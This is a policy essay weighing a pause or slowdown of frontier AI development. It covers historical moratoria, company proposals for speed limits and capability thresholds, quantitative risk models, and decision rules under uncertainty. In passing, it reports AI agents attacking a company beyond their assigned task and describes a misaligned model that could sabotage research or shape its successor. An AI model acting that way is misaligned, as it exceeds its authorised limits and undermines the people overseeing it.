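Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow improvements in methods, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. This approach is closer to the hardwired pause. It seems safer for an agreement between rivals, because inspectors can count chips and factories more reliably than they can track ideas.

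### What Beijing and Washington have said

Both designs need the United States and China to want a pause. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part. Trump rejects a slowdown and, according to Ynet's *עמק הסיליקון רוצה לבלום את ה-AI. טראמפ וסין מסרבים לעצור*, expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the world.

Beijing also reacted with hostility to the American executives' appeal for a slower pace in September 2026, calling it a "hypocritical Cold War tactic", according to Ynet. State newspapers, led by the *Global Times*, accused American companies of seeking a regulatory monopoly and trying to hold China back. This suspicion is understandable because the companies' leaders also asked for tighter restrictions on exports of chips and lithography machines to China. But Chinese intelligence officials have warned that American models such as Claude Mythos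 threaten China's infrastructure, so Beijing does take some dangers of frontier AI seriously.

Export restrictions have mixed effects on a future agreement. In Gan's model, they lengthen the time China would need to catch up. They also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would make a worldwide halt to chip production harder to enforce. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that letting Chinese developers use American chips in foreign data centres had drawn business away from Chinese chip factories. The US government no longer allows this access.

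In September 2026 the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Hindustan Times column, however, finds little evidence that China wants to manage AI jointly. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together. Doing this before anyone agrees to a pause would make a later agreement easier to monitor.

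### Three earlier moratoria

Sceptics often cite nuclear weapons. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five countries had recognised nuclear arsenals when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping the number down. Eichengreen and his co-authors read the same history as a reason to try. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a partial failure, but President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The treaty also limited who could have a known weapon and did not stop the existing nuclear powers from improving theirs, so three actual moratoria are closer comparisons for a pause in AI.

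In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and combining DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Nobody had the legal power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The moratorium largely ended in February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules to replace it. The rules required stricter precautions for experiments with greater estimated danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists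 it funded.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases, but the scientists had much less to lose than AI companies do. They stopped for about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Homeland Security News Wire notes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The organisers also used the time to prepare a replacement for the moratorium, which the 2023 open letter on AI could only ask others to do.

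The US government had more direct control over gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in government laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. Officials asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. Foreign laboratories without American funding could continue their experiments.

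The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create dangerous new pathogens. Officials had wanted time to design such a review, so the pause achieved its immediate purpose. But the review did not settle the dispute, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A government can quickly stop work it funds, but frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. Control over chips might give governments similar power over them.

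The nuclear test moratorium is the closest parallel to a pause by the United States and China. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November. Without a treaty or inspectors, the three countries refrained from nuclear test explosions for almost three years while negotiators argued over a permanent ban and how many inspections it should allow. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then the United States had declared that it no longer felt bound, though it had not resumed testing.

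The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. After preparing in secret, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. The pause held longer than would be possible in Gan's main example, but it ended with the kind of sudden breakout and burst of activity that opponents of an AI pause fear.

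In 1963 the three countries signed a narrower agreement that lasted. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could largely detect from outside the others' territory. Underground tests stayed legal because the three could not agree on inspections. Negotiators on AI could likewise start by covering training runs that need 100,000 chips and leave out small experiments that nobody can yet detect. Such an agreement would be easier to keep, but it would not stop researchers from finding methods that make large training runs unnecessary.

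## What can limits short of a full stop achieve?

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that frontier AI development needed limits, though neither has asked for a moratorium. Slowing development lets companies keep improving and selling their models, so they and their customers lose less than they would under a halt. It may also achieve much less, depending on what the limit restricts and how much safety researchers learn in the extra time.

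### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project has proposed four limits that the US government could impose on its own companies.

| Limit | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on capability work | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 per cent for customers, 25 per cent for safety research | How companies divide their compute, and whether they publish their safety research |
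| Lag on models used for AI research | Nine months | Which models help with the research |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1 per cent per company | How dangerous the company's work is |

The project would start with the pause, because it needs almost no preparation, and then replace it with either minimum shares or a lag. The cap on risk would come last, once competent assessors exist. Even the pause has loopholes, since companies could stockpile training data and keep making existing models cheaper to run.

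Under the minimum shares in the table, companies would have 5 per cent of their compute left for capability research. They might cheat by having an outside firm use their models to generate training data, then buying the data. The project would therefore ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

Auditors would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments serve both purposes. The project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this compute to make its models stronger would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's best methods, because they would have to reveal them. The project suggests starting at about 5 per cent, with a few exceptions from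 publication, and raising the share once the system works.

Under a lag, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. The public would probably get new models before companies used them for research.

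If AI contributes little to AI research, companies would lose little by using older models for that research, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will sustain itself have less reason to oppose a lag. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so.

The cap on risk would limit the danger directly and, unlike the other three limits, reward companies for reducing it. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. A company could stay under that maximum and continue its work by choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

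The project's example cap of 1 per cent a month is very loose. If three companies each ran at that level for 18 months, their combined hazard would be 0.54, which means a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The project chose such a high figure because it doubts that companies could do much better during rapid progress.

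The cap also depends on estimates that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. According to the project, METR's existing assessments contain no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Shares of compute are a cruder measure, but an auditor who misreported them would be easier to catch.

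### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in ways that went beyond their task. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He wanted outside evaluators in every frontier company, common limits among democratic countries, and coordination with China alongside export controls.

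On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for US legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details:

- companies assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as those of releasing them;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models;
- evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
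- companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve future models;
- the authorities can block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain thresholds and its safeguards have not improved to match.

Amodei proposes a wait before a new model helps to build the next one, so that people have time to study it. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. The company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

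Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His wait is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's lag, so one can put both into Gan's equations. A nine-month lag would lengthen Gan's 18-month scenario to about 25.6 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. A three-month wait would lengthen it to about 21.5 months and leave the chance at roughly 75 per cent. Lags slow research most towards the end, when models improve fastest and are already dangerous, so the extra months add nearly as much hazard as safety research removes.

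These figures assume that safety research continues at its usual rate. They also leave out the benefit Amodei has in mind, that people might find a fault in a model before it influences its successor. If evaluators were good at finding such faults, even a short wait could be worth more than calculated.

### OpenAI's evolving limit

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

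Companies would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which has become harder as models have improved.

The proposed limits would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while its models became much better at difficult work.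 Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because OpenAI measures them on its own internal code.

The proposal has no initial limit, inspector or penalty, as Diario TI points out. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal is in some respects vaguer than OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which raised the possibility of limiting how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international agency that could inspect developers.

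Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. The difference matters because companies gain from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership. Each gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In the model, a binding limit on capability research, set at the level best for the three companies together, would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent.

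A rule that only required each company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would leave the chance at 53.6 per cent, because the companies would still race. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. In this model, Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would achieve little without a common rule. But the 69 months is unrealistic for one country, because it is several times longer than the American lead over China.

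### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A 12-month pause delays development by a known amount, but the remaining risk depends on what researchers learn in that time. A cap on risk holds companies back until the danger is low enough, however long that takes. Amodei proposes both a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days and, in his last principle, a limit that ties progress to safeguards, as Altman and Brockman's thresholds do.

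The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in 1974. A government that wants less pollution can tax every tonne or cap the number of tonnes. If it knows what cleaning up costs, it can get the same result either way. If it doesn't, a tax fixes how much firms will spend to avoid one more tonne but may let them pollute more than expected, while a cap fixes the pollution but may force firms to spend far more than expected. Weitzman showed that a cap does better when the harm from each further tonne rises steeply, as with a poison that is deadly above a certain dose, and that a tax does better when the cost of avoiding each further tonne rises steeply.

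Gan draws the parallel with AI, where the unknown is how productive safety research will be. The next table compares an initial 12-month pause in compute growth with a ceiling on monthly hazard. The pause figures for lower productivity come from Gan's formulas.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe after the 12-month pause | Delay under the risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The value Gan fitted | 40 per cent | 12 months |
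| Half of it | 57 per cent | 25 months |
| A quarter of it | 67 per cent | 52 months |

Weitzman's reasoning suggests fixing either the risk or the dates, whichever would do more harm if it overshot. The expected harm from a catastrophe rises roughly in proportion to its probability, but the harm from delay may jump when a rival takes the lead. A country with a rival one year behind therefore has reason to fix the dates, while countries that have agreed to slow down together have more freedom to hold the risk at a fixed level.

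The parallel is limited because polluters who face a tax adjust to their own costs, whereas a company in a fixed pause waits 12 months regardless of what it learns. A risk ceiling adjusts to what researchers learn, but it makes companies wait longest when safety research is least productive, which is when each month of waiting achieves least.

The AI Futures Project considers a well-run cap on risk the ideal policy, partly because it would slow companies late, when fast progress is most dangerous and AI models can help with safety research. With constant shares of compute, most of the added time comes early instead, and Gan's results give some reason to prefer the early months. He compared the rules in ten versions of the safety technology, with each rule set to use a year of delay.

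| Rule | Smallest benefit or worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with extra safety research | Risk falls 21 points | Risk falls 68 points |
| Minimum shares of compute | Risk falls 15 points | Risk falls 71 points |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Risk rises 12 points | Risk falls 36 points |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Risk rises 24 points | Risk falls 74 points |

A ceiling holds companies back mainly when their models are already dangerous, so if research is weak, it makes them spend longer with those models. It works best if research becomes more productive as models or compute improve, or if the danger continues beyond the period covered by Gan's model. Minimum shares or an early pause would be less risky for someone who doesn't know which of these conditions hold.

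### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks when a government can guarantee both that risk will stay below a ceiling and that the country will not fall more than a year behind schedule. His ceiling is a combined monthly hazard of 0.0492 for three companies, or about 1.6 per cent each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

The calculation starts with the last and most dangerous model. Without any safety knowledge, just using it would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Gan defines the unit of safety knowledge so that S units multiply the hazard by e^(−S).

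| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed for the last model | ln(2.82 / 0.0492) | 4.05 units |
| Fastest learning, with all compute in safety research | 0.0861 × 2.74 | 0.236 units a month |
| Shortest time to comply | 4.05 / 0.236 | 17.2 months |
| Time the deadline allows | 18 + 12 | 30 months |
| Lowest productivity that could be enough | 17.2 / 30 | 0.57 of the fitted value |

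Because of diminishing returns, putting all compute into safety research speeds up learning only 2.74 times. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value, even this effort would take more than 30 months. In that case no rule could satisfy both promises, because pausing, slowing down or reordering work would neither reduce the knowledge a company needs nor produce it any faster. The actual threshold is higher than 0.57, because the company also needs compute to develop the final model.

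The result does not require a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, as long as the ceiling falls in step with that chance. If the chance at full speed were 25 per cent but the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the company would need only about 2.5 units of knowledge. Compliance would take at least 10.5 months, and the lowest productivity that could be enough would fall to 0.35.

Keeping to the ceiling would not guarantee a low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months adds up to 1.476, which means a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk would be much lower if the hazard stayed far below the ceiling in most months. A government that wanted to limit total risk could instead limit companies' cumulative hazard over the whole period.

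### Learn first, then replay

Gan also looks for a plan that is sure to keep both promises. In his learn-then-replay plan, the company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, while its capabilities stand still. It then develops new models on its original schedule, exactly a year late. By then capability research needs only an eighth of its compute, so the rest can go to safety research until month 30.

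This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that minimum, the company gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the first year and 2.78 during development. The total of 4.74 is higher than the 4.05 in the table because training the last model adds as much hazard as using it, so the company must halve the hazard once more. The company just meets the ceiling at the end, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent at the fitted productivity.

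Nobody knows whether another plan could keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69. If half of all knowledge becomes useless as capabilities advance, learn-then-replay needs productivity above the fitted value.

The extra safety means customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan values their loss by how much compute serves them and how good the models are.

| Plan | Productivity needed | Service lost over two years | Service lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity |
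|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | All | 13 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40 per cent of compute for safety | 1.00 | About half | 4.1 per cent | 8 per cent |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5 per cent for safety | 1.08 | About half | 4.7 per cent | 9 per cent |

The last plan exceeds the ceiling at the fitted productivity, though the total risk is still low. The five-year losses look modest because services are much better and more plentiful in the later years, after the company returns to its normal use of compute. But a company that sold nothing for 30 months could hardly pay for its chips, so a government would probably have to finance the safest plan. Even the 7.5-month version would leave customers without frontier models for most of a year.

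Good evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore help customers a great deal. If the government could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, rather than only those below 0.69, the five-year loss would fall from 13 to 4.1 per cent. Learn-then-replay also begins with a full stop to capability research, so in Gan's scenario a pause helps a later limit on risk to work.

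### Too weak or too convenient?

Critics disagree about whether Amodei's limits go too far or not far enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had read the first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

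Häggström assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six of 90 days would add almost 18 months if companies made no progress while they waited, but they could keep working with the previous model, so the real delay would be shorter. Häggström's criticism is therefore strongest against Anthropic's 14 days, but also has some force against the wait Amodei wants in law.

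Representative Casar responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). The blogger thezvi supports risk reports, audits and embedded evaluators but doubts that the proposals are strong enough. A company could write a report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect their secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone took part. Amodei's fear of authoritarian rivals would not apply to such a pause, although his other objections might.

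Other critics suspect self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't mention aligning the officials who could switch it off. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between Anthropic's appeal and its plans at the time to go public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

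Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly restrain the leaders, since a start-up still catching up would not have to wait. Testing and licensing would cost a small company more relative to its size. A rule that 70 per cent of compute must serve customers would be harder still on a newcomer with few customers. Amodei's export controls would benefit American companies commercially, but they could also lengthen the lead that makes it possible to slow down.

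## How can one choose when nobody agrees on the odds?

Häggström wants frontier AI developers to stop, while Amodei wants them to slow down. Neither can give the other a measured probability of catastrophe, and a government that hears both can't wait for them to agree. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it is an open problem which methods can help people trade off conflicting aims in frontier AI decisions when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

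Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when the odds are disputed. To use them, one lists the possible futures and the available policies, then judges how well each policy would turn out in each future. The rules differ in how they turn these judgments into a choice.

### One table, three rules

Suppose there are four possible futures:

- A: the default outcome is benign, and AI causes no catastrophe even without new policies;
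- B: the main danger is identified and treatable, like biological misuse that classifiers can mostly stop;
- C: people lose control of AI, but more time for safety research would prevent this;
- D: a rival that stays outside any pause is close enough to take the lead.

The scores below run from 0 for the worst result to 100 for the best. They are made up to illustrate the comparison.

| Policy | A: benign | B: treatable danger | C: loss of control | D: rival takes the lead |
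|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Targeted measures | 95 | 85 | 30 | 60 |
| Moratorium | 70 | 75 | 80 | 25 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every future and better in at least one. The economist Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated policy. The hard part is choosing among the rest. Here no policy dominates another, but continuing beats targeted measures only in A, and by just 5 points.

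The oldest rule is to maximise expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each score by the probability of that future and adding the results. If all four futures are equally likely, targeted measures have an expected value of (95 + 85 + 30 + 60) / 4, or 67.5, compared with 62.5 for the moratorium and 52.5 for continuing.

Under maximin, which needs no probabilities, one chooses the policy whose worst result is best. The worst score is 30 for targeted measures, 25 for the moratorium and 20 for continuing, so maximin also favours targeted measures. *Great Expectations. Part II*, a paper on decision rules, compares maximin to playing against an adversary who always picks the worst future for whatever policy one has chosen.

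Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it measures each policy by its regret, which is the difference between its score and the best score available in the same future. In C, for example, the moratorium scores 80 and targeted measures score 30, so choosing targeted measures has a regret of 50. One then chooses the policy whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Regret in D | Largest regret |
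|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 0 | 45 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Targeted measures | 5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Moratorium | 30 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

This rule favours the moratorium. It is the best policy only in C, but it is never more than 35 points behind the best, while targeted measures can be 50 points behind.

Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules, but they lead to different choices. So advising governments to be cautious about AI doesn't tell them which policy to choose. Manski concludes that when no policy dominates the others, one can call a choice reasonable but can't prove it is best.

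In medicine, a planner can reduce the largest possible regret by giving some patients one treatment and the rest another. But a moratorium covering half the world can't be expected to give half the protection, so policies that combine a pause with targeted measures need their own scores.

### The odds at which a moratorium wins

If every future is given the same probability, the result depends on how one divides up the futures. Suppose someone splits C into two futures, one with loss of control over AI inside a company and the other with loss of control over AI that has spread across the internet, and gives both the same scores as C. Across the five equally likely futures, the moratorium then averages 66 and targeted measures 60, which reverses the ranking even though nobody has learned anything. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulating unknown risks, argues that equal weights are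 essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to prefer one set of probabilities doesn't make the futures equally likely.

A more useful question is how likely C would have to be for the moratorium to be the better choice. Here p is the probability of C, and A, B and D each have probability (1 − p)/3.

| Policy | Score in C | Average score in A, B and D | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted measures | 30 | 80 | 30p + 80(1 − p) |
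| Moratorium | 80 | 56.7 | 80p + 56.7(1 − p) |

The moratorium gains 50 points in C and loses an average of 23.3 elsewhere. If p is the probability of C, the moratorium has the higher expected value when 50p > 23.3(1 − p), that is, when p exceeds 23.3 / 73.3, or about 32 per cent.

The break-even probability for C depends on how the remaining probability is split. It is 17 per cent if all the rest lies on B, where a moratorium does little harm compared with targeted measures, 33 per cent if it lies on A and 41 per cent if it lies on D. With these scores, people who put C below 17 per cent should therefore prefer targeted measures to a moratorium whatever they think about rivals, and people who put it above 41 per cent should prefer the moratorium. Only people in between need to argue about how likely the other futures are. By the same calculation, continuing beats targeted measures only if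 A is more than 81 per cent likely, with the rest split equally.

Regulators use this kind of break-even analysis when they know the range of possible outcomes but not the odds within it. *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the rule is worth having. The essay tentatively suggests that most regulatory problems are bounded in this way and that complete ignorance of the odds is rare.

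With AI, the range may still be too wide to settle the choice. C is also narrower than the "chance of catastrophe" that forecasters usually estimate, because it covers only loss of control that more time would prevent. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 25 per cent, and thinks extra time would prevent it in half of those cases, would put C at 12.5 per cent.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) suggests building an estimate from parts that have some precedent: whether researchers will develop AI more capable than people, whether it will pursue the wrong goals, and whether this would end in disaster. But modest disagreements about the parts can produce a large disagreement about the result. Suppose one person puts these probabilities at 80, 50 and 50 per cent and gives extra time a 60 per cent chance of preventing the disaster. C is then 12 per cent.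 Another person who says 90, 70, 70 and 80 per cent gets 35 per cent, so their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 32 per cent line.

The break-even point also depends on the scores. People who care a great deal about future generations might score targeted measures at 0 in C instead of 30, because extinction would mean those generations never live. That change would lower the break-even point from 32 to 23 per cent.

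### The precautionary principle

Many supporters of strict rules would rather not depend on such calculations. The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI meets this condition because so many leading experts are alarmed, and compares their case to that of the small island states that asked for action on climate change in the 1990s, when the science was less settled.

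*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, uses similar reasoning to justify a halt. It recommends conservative limits on development rather than risking overshooting, because nobody can reliably predict when AI models will become dangerous. Tokson wants lawmakers to use maximin, but his example is a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers. The bill is much closer to the targeted row of the table than to the moratorium, which fits what maximin recommends there.

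The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has given a simple example of when such caution makes sense. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, most people would take B. Gardiner relies on three conditions from John Rawls, under which maximin is a sensible rule:

- one cannot assign reliable probabilities;
- one cares little about what one could gain beyond the safe result;
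- the other options could end in ways that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

For AI, the condition about probabilities holds at least in part. Whether people care little about the gains depends on the length of the moratorium. By Jones's formulas, a short pause might pass this test because a one-year delay sacrifices little, but a permanent ban would not because it can sacrifice a great deal. The remaining condition is the hardest to satisfy because it requires a safe option, and a moratorium is not safe for someone who thinks it would give a dictatorship the most powerful AI.

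Sunstein makes this objection in general form in *Paralyzing Principle*. Spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can be as sensible as buying insurance, but there are risks on every side, so taking precautions against all of them would mean forbidding every step, "including no step at all". In the table, for example, if any score of 30 or less counts as a disaster, a rule against risking disaster forbids continuing and targeted measures because of C, and the moratorium because of D.

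Waiting for more information doesn't avoid the choice either. While it studies the matter, the government can delay regulation and let development continue, or it can delay development, which is a moratorium. People on both sides can therefore say they only want to wait until more is known.

Supporters could make the principle more precise by saying that a policy is unacceptable if it makes catastrophe more likely than an alternative does. If two policies are equally likely to end in catastrophe, the principle would rule out neither. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that this version conflicts with the ordinary idea that, other things being equal, a bad result should be as unlikely as possible. Suppose two policies each carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first also has a 60 per cent chance of a recession and a 30 per cent chance of prosperity,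 while the second has a 30 per cent chance of a recession and a 60 per cent chance of prosperity. Anyone would choose the second, but the principle as stated does not rule out the first.

Supporters of the principle can drop the part about equal probabilities and use ordinary cost-benefit reasoning to break ties. That resolves the example, but Stewart proves that a version of the principle without this part also conflicts with other reasonable requirements. The results hold even when people can compare only some of the probabilities, so deep uncertainty doesn't remove the conflict. They show that avoiding catastrophe can't be the single rule for every choice, but not that precaution is foolish.

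The precautionary principle is most useful for deciding who has to prove what. It is a good answer to people who say governments should ignore possible AI catastrophes until someone can measure their probability. But it helps little in choosing between a moratorium and strong targeted measures, because both are precautions.

### Which disasters and options are on the list?

All the rules depend on the list of futures, but maximin is especially sensitive to it. If someone removes D because they don't believe a rival could catch up, the moratorium's worst score rises from 25 to 70 and it becomes the maximin choice. If someone instead adds a future in which AI destroys civilisation whatever anyone does, all three policies have the same worst score, 0, and maximin provides no way to choose between them. The rankings by minimax regret and expected value don't change, because the choice of policy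 makes no difference in that future.

Maximin also ignores how much one gives up to avoid the worst result. In the table, it rejects the moratorium because 25 is less than 30, even though the moratorium is 50 points better in C. If the moratorium's score in D were 31, maximin would choose it. *‘We simply do not know’* therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is and what one loses by avoiding it. If the gap between the worst cases is small and the loss is large, there is little reason to follow maximin. The essay also warns that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for more likely harms.

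Evidence sometimes makes no difference to someone who follows maximin. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do under the present policy but learns only what share of them would prefer a new one, not how well they would do under it. Since the new policy could always turn out worse, a planner who follows maximin keeps the old one even if nearly everyone wants to change. If people's present welfare averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a planner who follows minimax regret adopts the new policy once more than 60 per cent prefer it. Nobody knows how the present policy on frontier AI will turn out, so maximin does not automatically favour keeping it.

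Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding a bad option to the list can change the choice between two better ones. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to beat the rival, with scores of 90, 30, 5 and 85 in the four futures. It would be disastrous in C, and its largest regret is 75, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in D from 60 to 85, which increases the moratorium's regret there from 35 to 60. The largest regret of targeted measures is still 50, so the rule now selects them instead of the moratorium.

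When people choose by regret, adding an option can reverse their choice between two others. Most people would find this odd, like a diner who switches from soup to salad on hearing that the restaurant also has snails. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such reversals are very common. It also cites a classic result by the statistician Leonard Savage, that anyone who obeys certain plausible principles must act as if they were maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. Other sets of principles, however, lead to minimax regret.

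The regret rule has some merit here, because if a crash programme could protect a country from its rival, a government that paused would have given up more than it thought. But advocates could add extreme proposals just to change the result. A government using the rule should include only options it could carry out and check whether removing any of them changes the result.

### Testing a policy against many futures

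Robust decision-making starts from a proposed policy, whereas analysts usually start by predicting what will happen and then look for the best response. In the method Lempert (2019) describes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, analysts use computers to test the policy against many plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they revise the policy and test it again. Regional planners in Sacramento, for instance, tested a 2016 transport plan against 10,000 simulated futures that differed in fuel prices and other factors.

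For frontier AI, analysts could vary their assumptions about how productive safety research is, how soon a rival would catch up, how dangerous existing models are, and how much of the danger targeted measures remove. Five values for each would give 625 possible futures. The analysts would also have to define failure, for example as a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. They might then find that a moratorium fails mainly when rivals are less than a year behind, and that targeted measures fail when most of the danger comes from something nobody has identified.

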